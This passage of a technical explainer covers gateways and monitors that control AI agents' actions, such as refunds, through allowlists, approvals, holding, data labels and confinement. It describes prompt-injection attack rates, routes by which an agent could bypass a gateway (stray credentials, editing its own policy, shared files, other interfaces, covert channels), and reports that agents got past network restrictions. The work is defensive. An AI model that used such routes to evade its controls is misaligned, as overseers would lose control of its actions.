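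Choosing one of 16 replies is simpler than solving a mathematics problem in a strict output format. The closest evidence is an older result. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can hinder reasoning but may improve classification, perhaps because a short list of answers allows fewer possible errors.

### Tasks that fit a template

The quality of an answer also depends on whether the permitted values can express it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* using two models. One model read untrusted text but couldn't act. It could pass only numbers, yes-or-no answers and values from a fixed list to the second model, which could act.

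| Task | What replaced the free text | Tasks completed, before and after | Attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Arranging a meeting | A list of time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

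The zeros follow from the design, since a time slot can't contain an instruction. A meeting request reduces to a few time slots without much loss, but a bug report has to explain what went wrong and when, which a list of categories can't do. The restriction also doesn't stop lies. A fake review can still give a product 10 out of 10, although the agent used the median score, which one fake review can't move far.

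By the same test, templates suit the shop's order updates, refund confirmations and collection notices, where the situations recur and the facts are in its records. A templated answer would be useless to a café owner whose espresso machine leaks only when the steam is on, and templates can't summarise a long complaint or draft an apology that responds to it. Before choosing, the shop could count how many replies from a past month its templates would have covered. For messages the templates don't cover, one of the 16 replies can promise a call from staff. If that reply goes out too often, the shop will need more templates, more staff or a return to free text with redaction.

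## What happens if the gateway is bypassed or fails?

Every control described so far acts only on what passes through the gateway. If the shop's assistant can reach the payment service directly, the gateway's refund limit doesn't apply. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every relevant action passes through the control, and this was Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor. No gateway product can provide complete mediation by itself. The people who install the gateway have to set it up and maintain it as the surrounding system changes.

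### Closing the other routes

The payment service issues refunds to any program that presents the shop's secret key. If the agent program has that key in its settings, a script written by the model could use it without calling issue_refund. The key should therefore be kept in the gateway, and the agent program should hold only a credential that the gateway accepts and the payment service doesn't. The shop also has to look for old copies of the key, for example on a test server, and replace the key if it can't be sure it has found them all.

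The agent's machine should be able to connect only to the gateway, so that a stray key on that machine is useless. Agents at AI companies got past network restrictions in 2026, so the shop should test its restrictions from inside the agent's environment as well as read the settings.

The agent also should not be able to change the policy or the log. If it can write to the folder that contains the policy file, it can raise its own refund limit, and the gateway will then enforce the higher limit. Only the gateway should be able to add log entries, and nobody should be able to edit them.

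*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype that controls the credentials of agents that change cloud servers. An agent first obtains a signed certificate for one approved change, then submits it to the broker, a gateway that checks the certificate like any other bound approval. The broker also confirms that the policy has not changed since the approval and that the servers are still in the state the approval was based on.

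If everything is in order, the broker gets a temporary credential from the cloud provider, makes the change and records the outcome. The cloud provider must reject changes from anyone else. If neither the provider nor the broker's software can enforce a limit in the approval, the broker refuses the change.

The check on the current state would also suit refunds, because a colleague might have sent the café a replacement machine between Lena's approval and the payment. But the check can be too strict. When He and Yu allowed no differences, the broker refused 4.2% of requests in a simulation where the background changes were minor, such as an edited description.

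The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, and 137 milliseconds to changes on Amazon's cloud. Checking the current state and obtaining the credential took nearly all of that time. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes but 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows, so a thief could use a stolen Amazon credential for longer, though only for its narrow purpose.

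He and Yu ran 1,000 test cases for each of nine problems, such as altered requests and reused certificates, and the broker refused every one. All of these requests reached the broker, so the tests did not cover attempts to bypass it. The protection against bypass depends on the assumption that no agent has its own credential, and He and Yu acknowledge that an agent with one could avoid the whole system.

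### Inside the framework or outside it

Many developers put the check in the agent's framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, because most frameworks come with an approval feature. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs that involved no model. Five of them can pause for approval before an action, but in all five, pausing one action did not pause another that was due to run at the same time.

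Suppose the assistant responds to the café by making two tool calls at once, one to issue the $4,000 refund and one to send an email confirming it. The framework holds the refund until Maya and Lena approve it, but sends the email immediately. If they refuse the refund, the café will already have an email confirming it.

Khan confirmed the pattern with 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps did.

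How often this matters depends on how often a model proposes such calls together. On ten tasks Khan wrote to make this possible, GPT-4o did so 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. However, planted instructions could reliably cause it.

In all six frameworks, under at least some settings, an action could also take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In both versions of LangGraph, an action that came before the approval request ran again when the work resumed. Khan doesn't necessarily consider these behaviours bugs, because no framework formally promises otherwise, but they differ from what an operator would expect of a feature that pauses or cancels work.

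Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before the tool performs it. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about one millisecond per action. But SoundGate holds only actions marked as needing approval, so the shop would have to mark the confirmation email as well. Alternatively, the gateway could send the email from a template once the payment had gone through.

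A gateway that runs as a separate program can't check a tool's actions if the tool never calls it. SoundGate's simplest installation relies on a wrapper, a few lines of code around each tool that request permission before the tool acts. If a developer forgets to add the wrapper to a new tool, the tool's actions run unchecked and without an error message.

Khan therefore tried two ways of making the operating system enforce the route. One puts the agent in an isolated network where it can reach only SoundGate. The other leaves the network unchanged and has the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuse connections to any address except SoundGate's. Either way, a tool without a wrapper fails the first time it tries to contact an outside service, so the developer soon discovers the mistake.

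| Where the check is | If a developer forgets to connect a new tool | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's framework | The action runs unchecked | The framework pausing everything it should |
| In a separate program, reached through a wrapper | The action runs unchecked | A wrapper on every tool |
| In a separate program, with network or kernel enforcement | The action fails with an error | No other way out, such as a shared file |
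| In a broker that holds the only credentials | The outside service refuses the action | The service rejecting everyone but the broker |

The shared file in the third row matters because a tool can cause an effect without using the network. It might write an instruction to a file, for example, and another program might later carry out that instruction. Khan tested three local routes of this kind. All three worked without further restrictions, but none worked once the operating system limited file writes and communication between programs. The sandbox in Jing's benchmark imposed the same kind of restriction.

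It makes sense for the shop to restrict both the agent's network access and its credentials. Restricting the agent's network doesn't stop a thief from using a leaked payment key on another computer. But if someone leaves a second valid key in the agent's settings, the network restriction prevents the agent from using it.

### Several routes to the same refund

Some agents can operate a screen as well as call tools. Suppose the shop's staff issue refunds on a web page, but the payment software also accepts typed commands and requests from other programs. A rule that covers only the web page would leave the other two routes open. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to grant others read access to a code repository. The on-screen dialog has a check, but a typed command that changes the same settings does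 not.

Zhu and Wang propose listing every route that can produce each effect, translating each request into a common description of its effect, and applying one policy to that description. Their sample system has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. Their method would let the shop apply its $100 threshold to a refund whether the agent clicked a button or sent a command.

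An approval should nevertheless be valid for only one interface, because interfaces may fill in missing details differently. If the web page refunds only the price of an item by default and the typed command also refunds the delivery charge, approving a refund through the web page does not approve refunding the delivery charge. In Zhu and Wang's design, an agent that switches interfaces loses its approval and has to request another. The gateway must also keep a single history across all interfaces, or an agent could read confidential data through one and send it out through another.

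Zhu and Wang tested their design on a reference system, not in a working company. The design's guarantees cover only the routes on the list, and a software update can add an unlisted one. The shop can avoid most of this work by giving its assistant only the four tools and no access to a screen or command line.

### PayPal's gateway

PayPal describes its AI gateway in detail in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026). PayPal reports that, as of September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. The gateway controls which models people and programs may use, how much they may spend and what data may leave the company. A separate gateway controls access to tools.

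To use a model, a program presents an internal PayPal credential to the gateway. The gateway checks it, adds the credential that the model's provider requires and forwards the request. Since the program never receives the provider's credential, it can't leak that credential or use it to contact the provider directly.

In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests per second, the gateway added a median delay of 4 milliseconds and at most 11 milliseconds for 99% of requests. The benchmark used a simulated model that always took 110 milliseconds to respond, and did not count the time the gateway spends on the reply. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could check it from memory. The delay in ordinary use depends on which policies apply, and is probably longer when the gateway has to search the text for personal data.

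PayPal also reports 99.999% availability, based on its own measure of "availability to business". This does not necessarily mean that the gateway is unavailable for only about five minutes a year, as 99.999% ordinary uptime would. All these figures come from PayPal.

### Failing open and failing closed

When part of a gateway breaks, the gateway can fail closed, blocking the requests it cannot check, or fail open, letting them through. Sasidharan and colleagues list what their gateway does in each case.

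| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The service that controls access is unavailable | The gateway rejects the request |
| The access policy produces an error | The gateway denies the request |
| The spending policy produces an error | The gateway denies the request, or only logs the error if the policy is on trial |
| A data-protection check cannot finish | The gateway does not send the request |
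| The configuration is invalid at start-up | The gateway refuses to start |
| A policy update fails to load | The last good version stays in force |
| The service that collects measurements is unavailable | Requests continue as normal |
| The user disconnects partway through a reply | The gateway still records the usage |

They reason that an access rule is of little value if it silently stops applying during an outage, but that a fault in the measurements should never stop people working.

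This division suits the shop, provided it doesn't treat every record as a measurement. The shop can lose a chart of response times for an hour without harm. But the gateway needs the record of the day's refunds to enforce the refund cap, so if that record is unavailable, new refunds have to wait.

An earlier version of PayPal's gateway kept usage records in a queue in memory and lost some without warning when the queue was full, the software shut down or a user disconnected. The current version writes them to the log that its network software keeps for every request, including rejected ones. A crash can now lose only the last few seconds of records.

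Keeping the last good version of a policy also means that the shop's assistant keeps its old permissions if the failed update was meant to suspend it. He and Yu's broker handles withdrawn approvals more strictly. It checks with a central service every five seconds whether approvals are still valid, and refuses all changes if the last answer it received is more than five seconds old. In tests, it began rejecting withdrawn approvals after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. But a short fault in the central service would stop all work. The shop could use this stricter method only for its list of suspended agents and keep the last good version of everything else.

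PayPal's data-protection check also fails closed, so the gateway blocks a request if the check breaks down. This doesn't help if the check finishes but misses a card number. For uses that require the check, the gateway searches prompts with fixed patterns and a detection model that runs inside the company. It then blocks the request or redacts the sensitive data it finds, reversibly where the reply needs the original values. Sasidharan and colleagues describe the check as a way to reduce exposure, not to eliminate it.

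### Changing the rules

Anyone who can change the gateway's policy can permit whatever the gateway forbids, so policy changes need their own control. At PayPal, administrators in each business unit can propose new spending limits for their unit. An administrator with company-wide authority then approves or rejects the change and must give a reason for a rejection. Nobody may approve their own request. An approval can also be tied to the exact edit that the administrator reviewed, like the bound approvals for refunds.

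The control has exceptions. PayPal approves some limit changes automatically, and a business unit can switch off a model for its own staff without asking. The approval step also applies only to changes that come from business units. The shop has only a few important rules, so it could reasonably require two people for any change to its refund thresholds, whoever proposes it.

PayPal usually runs a new rule in a log-only "shadow mode" before enforcing it. Administrators can also test a draft rule against recorded spending. This is useful because a new limit covers the whole current period. If an administrator introduces a monthly limit of $50 on the 20th, anyone who has already spent $60 that month loses access immediately.

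A trial of this kind is good at finding rules that are too strict, because the log records legitimate requests that the gateway would have refused. A rule that is too lax may leave nothing in the log, so each time the shop changes a rule, it should also test requests that the gateway ought to refuse, such as a $5,000 refund with one approval.

PayPal records every policy change in an append-only log. It also shows administrators both the saved policy and the one in force. Otherwise, an administrator could save a stricter limit, see it on the screen and not realise that the gateway was still using the old one.

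### The costs of centralisation

A gateway that holds every credential is an attractive target, as Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to AI models, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the altered versions appeared to contain code to collect passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and send them to an outside address. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also says that they contained malware for stealing credentials.

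According to LiteLLM, the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. This count may include repeated downloads by automated systems, so it is not the number of victims. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image of the gateway were not affected, because the image uses fixed versions of its components and did not install the altered packages.

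*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains the likely cause. The system that built and published LiteLLM also ran Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing which version to use. All the steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. When attackers compromised the scanner, they could read those credentials. LiteLLM has since begun separating the steps, replacing the long-lived credentials with temporary ones and signing its releases.

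A separate flaw affected LiteLLM's gateway itself, in the step that checks a caller's key. OSV's *LiteLLM*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains that someone without a valid key could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, which could give them access to the credentials the gateway manages. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026) cites a report by the security company Sysdig that attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within about 36 hours of its publication in an advisory database.

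The two incidents require different precautions. Keeping the gateway on one version protects against a malicious update but also delays repairs. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* reports that the flaw was present in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which include 1.83.0, the clean version that LiteLLM released after the March attack. The shop therefore needs someone who checks each new version before installing it and can install an urgent repair within a day.

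Centralisation also makes outages more serious. He and Yu describe their broker as a single point of failure, because no agent can make changes while it is down. If the shop's gateway and its payment service each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds, which need both, work only about 99.8% of the time. A second copy of the gateway protects against a broken machine, but not against a faulty policy that both copies load.

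A faulty policy caused a worldwide outage at Google on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields entered the system that checks policies and usage limits for the company's services. The change spread around the world within seconds and crashed the checking software in every region. Google had introduced the software's new code region by region, but the fault went unnoticed because the faulty part ran only when a policy of that kind arrived. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's conclusion that enabling the feature gradually would have exposed the fault during testing.

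Google's system also applied one set of policies at many checkpoints, although it was not an AI gateway. Validating each policy and keeping the last good version, as PayPal does, would probably catch blank fields. It wouldn't catch a wrong value in a valid policy, such as an approval threshold of $10,000 instead of $1,000, because that policy would load normally everywhere. To limit the damage, the shop can introduce each new policy on one copy of the gateway and watch it for a day before updating the others.

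The shop can also keep one limit outside the gateway. If the payment service allows a daily maximum on refunds made with a key, the shop can set that maximum from an account the gateway cannot access. The maximum would then still apply if an attacker took over the gateway or an administrator loaded the wrong policy.

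## What can these controls guarantee in principle?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, provided that certain conditions hold. The central proof about gateways is only a few lines long, and nearly all the difficulty is in meeting its conditions.

### The command-gate theorem

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a gateway called a command gate. It has a finite list A of action types, such as "issue a refund". It also has a function σ that takes an action a, its parameters p and the context c (such as the user's identity) and returns "allow" or "deny". The model proposes an action, and a separate program runs it if σ returns "allow".

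The theorem has three conditions: every action passes through the gate, the gate computes σ correctly and deterministically, and no language model takes part in the decision. Then, whatever the model outputs:

if an action runs, then a is in A and σ(a, p, c) = allow

To prove this, suppose that a denied action ran. Every action passes through the gate, so the gate must have run it. But the gate runs only listed actions that σ allows, so σ can't have denied this one.

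The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it applies to any model, however capable, even one that an attacker controls completely. But the guarantee no longer applies if any of its conditions fails, and a more capable model may be better at finding a fault in the gateway or a route around it. The theorem also does not establish how likely the conditions are to hold.

Even systems built for this purpose have failed to meet a condition. The simplest form of Khan's SoundGate misses any tool without a wrapper, an early version of ScopeGate got a comparison wrong, and an early version of Jing's system ran a file that had changed after approval.

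Even when the theorem holds, it is useless if the model can write to the context, because the model can then change a "deny" into an "allow" without breaking any of the conditions. This happened with the absent vice-president, whose approval existed only in the conversation. The shop therefore has to take the context from its own records.

The theorem covers human approval if the context includes recorded approvals. The gateway can then guarantee that no refund above $1,000 runs without two recorded approvals, but it can't guarantee that Maya and Lena were right to approve one. A language-model judge can't replace σ, but the shop can add one that can only refuse, so an attacker who fools the judge still can't run anything that σ denies.

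### Rules that a gateway can enforce by refusing

Some rules can't be enforced by deciding whether to allow each action as it arrives. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can respond only by stopping it. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what has happened so far, but not on what will happen next or what might have happened instead.

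Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a rule is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite history and nothing later can repair it. Write P(x) for "run x obeys the rule":

if P(x) is false, then x begins with a finite history h such that P is false for every continuation of h

The shop's rule that no refund above $1,000 runs without two approvals is a safety property, because running the refund without them violates the rule and a later approval doesn't undo the violation. The cap of $500 per customer per day is also a safety property, but the gateway has to remember earlier refunds to enforce it. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it stops any attempt to send.

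Safety properties combine well. If one monitor enforces the approval rule and another enforces the cap, a program that runs under both monitors obeys both rules. But a gateway can satisfy every safety property by refusing every request.

For this reason, a gateway can't guarantee that every accepted return eventually leads to a refund. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite history violates it, because the refund may still come later, and stopping the assistant doesn't produce the refund. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

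A five-day deadline makes the rule about returns a safety property, because a violation can be detected on day six. A monitor still can't enforce the rule, because it can stop the assistant from acting but can't keep the deadline from passing. The gateway can at most warn the staff on day four.

Rules that compare different runs also fall outside the class. Suppose the shop requires that no reply to Ana reveal anything about Ben. The sentence "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" could be harmless, or the choice of "Tuesday" could depend on Ben's record. Checking this requires knowing what the assistant would have written if Ben's record had been different. A monitor that sees only one run has to enforce a stricter rule, such as never opening Ben's record while serving Ana, which may also prevent some harmless work.

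A program that analyzes an agent's plan before execution can check some rules that a monitor can't. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. In the shop, this could reject a plan that accepts a return but, on some path, never issues the refund. The agent has to write out its plan in advance, and the check may reject some safe plans because it treats loops cautiously. Even with a correct plan, the refund can fail if the payment service doesn't respond.

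### What holding an action adds

A gateway that refuses a call and tells the agent can't enforce any more rules, in Schneider's sense, than one that stops the agent altogether. Holding calls does let a gateway enforce more. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a monitor called an edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can therefore hold an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and release it later.

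Suppose the shop wants a refund and its confirmation email to go out together or not at all. After the refund alone, the history breaks this rule, but the email would repair it, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the assistant would have to refuse the refund. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the assistant also calls send_email, then release both. (In practice, the shop should still wait for the payment to go through before it sends the email.)

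Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties. For a run x that never ends, such a rule satisfies:

P(x) is true exactly when infinitely many finite beginnings of x obey P

Under a renewal property, a run may break the rule for a while but must keep returning to a state that obeys it. Every safety property is a renewal property. The proof also requires that doing nothing obeys the rule and that a program can check whether any finite history obeys it.

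A monitor still can't enforce the rule about returns in a busy shop. If some customer is always waiting for a refund, the history up to any given moment breaks the rule, so a monitor that must keep all actions in their original order would hold them all forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the equivalent example of a program that must eventually close every file or other resource it opens.

| The shop's rule | Kind of rule | What the gateway can do |
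|---|---|---|
| No refund above $1,000 without two approvals | Safety property | Refuse the call |
| A refund and its email go out together or not at all | Renewal property, but not a safety property | Hold the first call until the second arrives |
| Every accepted return eventually leads to a refund | Liveness property | Remind the staff |
| No reply to Ana depends on Ben's data | Comparison between runs | Enforce a stricter rule |

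Holding works only for actions that can wait. If the assistant needs a supplier's reply before it can continue, the gateway can't report the email requesting that reply as sent while holding it.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) built *KAIROS*, a gateway for coding agents that uses this method. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and KAIROS controls its access to the user's working files and the network. A written policy releases or refuses the clear cases and defers the others. The agent sees a deferred file change only in a temporary copy, and it receives a stand-in answer to a deferred request. A person or a language model later decides which deferred cases to release, but can't overrule the policy's refusals.

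In one example, the agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a small script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. The script might be useful or malicious, so KAIROS holds it. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the attempt, and the reviewer discards the script based on this evidence.

KAIROS (Hempel and colleagues) guarantees that every outside effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before release, and that refused effects never become visible outside. These guarantees assume that the agent has no other channel, that the monitor and its host work correctly, and that the model's provider isn't helping the attacker. KAIROS doesn't guarantee that the reviewer releases the right effects.

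Holding effects for review cut attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the 82.7% without a defence. Refusing every held effect without review gave about the same attack success, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks, so review saved a lot of legitimate work. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so the test covered the decisions but not the virtual machine. Holding effects reduced task success more on a harder benchmark with open-ended tasks and planted attacks. The agent kept 90% of its usual success on tasks with one held effect but only 62% on tasks with two or more, because later steps depended on effects that hadn't happened.

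A gateway can also edit a call before running it, for instance by lowering an amount. The edited call then needs its own check, because it may have a different effect. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves its full guarantee only for a certified version of its system, which checks the final call again. The version tested on benchmarks can repair a call without repeating the check, or restore a call that one of its two checks had blocked. The full guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version that achieved the low attack rates.

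### Harm that the rules permit

A gateway can enforce its policy perfectly and still allow harm. Suppose the shop caps the assistant's refunds at $2,000 a day in total. A manipulated assistant can still pay out $2,000 a day to people who aren't entitled to it, and if nobody notices for a week, the shop loses $14,000. The cap guarantees that the loss is no larger, so the shop should set the cap according to how much it can afford to lose before someone checks the accounts.

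Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. If the assistant splits a $1,200 refund into two of $600, each needs only one approver, so Maya alone could approve the whole amount. The shop can prevent this by basing the number of approvers on the total refunded for the order. But somebody has to think of each combination, and 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, without counting different call orders or arguments.

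The theorem holds even if the policy is wrong, for example because of a mistyped threshold. A rule can also be too narrow for its purpose. Schneider points out that the rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message.

Finally, free text can do harm even when the assistant takes no forbidden action. The assistant might tell the café that its warranty covers a cracked boiler when it doesn't, or persuade Maya to approve a refund she should refuse. KAIROS leaves harm from the agent's written answer outside its scope. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a filter judging text only by its content can reduce such problems but can't be guaranteed to catch every case.

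### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control can prevent some harmful combinations without a list of them. Each piece of data has a label that stays with it as a program copies or combines it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses confidentiality labels to record who may see the data and integrity labels to record which sources influenced it.

The best-known system of this kind for AI agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou and colleagues explain how it works. Suppose Omar asks the assistant to find the collection time in a courier's message and email it to the café.

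1. A "privileged" model reads Omar's request but not the courier's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the time, looks up the café's address in order 6120 and sends the email.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these steps and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. When the program reaches the message, a "quarantined" model without access to any tools reads it and returns only a time.
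4. Before send_email runs, a policy checks the labels on its arguments. The address came from the order record and the café may read the time, so the email goes out.

If the courier's message contains planted instructions, the quarantined model may return the wrong time. It can't add a step to the program or change the recipient, because the program was complete before either model read the message.

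Labels also help when find_order and send_email are used together. Suppose Ben's phone number may go only to Ben and the staff, and Ana's order only to Ana and the staff. If a program combines them into one summary, only the staff may read it, so the policy blocks emailing it to Ana. The assistant can still email Ana about her own order, which a ban on using both tools would prevent. Unlike redaction, the check doesn't depend on recognising a phone number in the text.

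#### What CaMeL costs

Agents complete much less of the user's work under CaMeL's protection. Two teams that built rival systems ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose task score measures how much of that work the agent completes.

| Test | Task score without and with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 82.7%, 38.0% | 47.0%, 0.2% |
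| Li and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B | 62.6%, 35.1% | 48.0%, 0.3% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.7%, 60.0% | 99.8%, 28.1% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8%, 57.0% | 100%, 36.1% |

All four tests showed a substantial loss of useful work, but their security results differ. Part of the difference may be because Li and colleagues' figures are for the most successful group of attacks on each model, whereas Hempel and colleagues used a single style of attack. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even with its policies switched off. The separation between the two models was enough to stop those attacks, so the test doesn't measure what the labels add.

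CaMeL also has to write its program before it knows what the agent will find. On the open-ended tasks that KAIROS had trouble with, Li and colleagues measured a task score of at most 3.75% for CaMeL. The shop could use CaMeL for routine jobs, but when a customer complains about an espresso machine, the assistant often has to read one answer before it can choose the next question.

Some of the drop in task completion caused by security checks may be avoidable. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent that checks labels at every step. It completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number CaMeL completed. The new agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. These results cover only one set of tasks and come from the team that built the agent.

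#### What labels can prove

Garby and colleagues also proved a property called noninterference, and had a computer check the proof. If two runs differ only in data that a reader isn't allowed to see, that reader should be equally likely to see any given output. For any two values s₁ and s₂ of the secret:

Pr(output | s₁) = Pr(output | s₂)

Schneider's monitor couldn't make this comparison between runs. The result holds for every agent written in their programming language, including those that generate and run new code, but it doesn't cover what a reader might learn from whether the program finishes. It also depends on the initial labels being correct, and a programmer can deliberately relax the rules at a marked point in the program.

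CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found edge cases that its tracking misses. For example, a program can reveal a secret by not taking a step, and a monitor that labels only the steps that run will miss this. The system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft has a proof, but only for one fixed type of agent.

A gateway outside the agent also can't follow a value through the model. KAIROS looks for known values in what the agent sends out, so it may miss one that the model has rewritten. The alternative is to assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote, which is safer but blocks much more legitimate work. CaMeL largely avoids this choice because its interpreter, not the privileged model, handles the data.

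### The confinement problem

Information can escape through channels that nobody thought to label, even if the data itself is labelled perfectly. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. The program may do its job properly and still leak the data. In the shop, the model is the program, and an attacker who has planted instructions is in the position of its owner.

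Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel. The program may write the data somewhere the owner can read it, such as a file. It may hide the data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as its bill. Or it may use a covert channel, something nobody intended for communication, such as the load it puts on the computer.

An automatic refund in the shop closely resembles Lampson's bill. If the model chooses the amount, it can pick any of 10,000 values from one cent to $100, so each refund can carry up to log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, to the customer. Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill from a published price list. Similarly, the gateway can calculate the refund from the order. The model then can't send a message through the amount, but it may still influence whether and when a refund arrives.

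Refusals can carry information too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see whether PACE blocked a call may learn something from that, and they don't prove a limit on how much. KAIROS doesn't try to prevent covert channels.

Total isolation would prevent leakage, but it would also make an assistant useless. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry. The limit of log₂(N) bits for a choice among N fixed replies is a guarantee of this kind.

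Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between uses, since it could otherwise store data and release it later. The shop should therefore start each customer's conversation with an empty memory. It should also limit what the assistant can read, because a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrong refund, which appears in the accounts.

### Guarantees and their conditions

Every guarantee in this table holds only if all relevant actions or text pass through the control and the control's software works correctly. The second column lists further conditions.

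| Control and guarantee | Further conditions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowlist with limits:** no unlisted or over-limit call runs | Correct policy; facts from records the model can't change | Harm within the limits; bad combinations |
| **Running total:** losses stay below a cap | All routes share one total; the gateway reserves money before paying | Losses up to the cap |
| **Multi-party approval:** an action runs only after k approvals of that exact call | Approvers are separate people; each approval works once | Mistakes, deception and collusion |
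| **Deterministic redaction:** no text that matches a rule goes out | Rules cover the formats in use | Unrecognised items; facts in other words |
| **Fixed templates:** only prepared messages go out, with at most log₂(N) bits per choice | Blanks filled from trusted records; timing reveals nothing | The wrong message; a few bits per reply |
| **Holding:** no effect becomes irreversible before release | The action can wait | A wrong decision to release; work based on stand-in answers |
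| **Data labels:** data reaches only permitted readers through tracked channels | Correct labels at the start; tracking covers every step | Covert channels; deliberate exceptions; lost usefulness |
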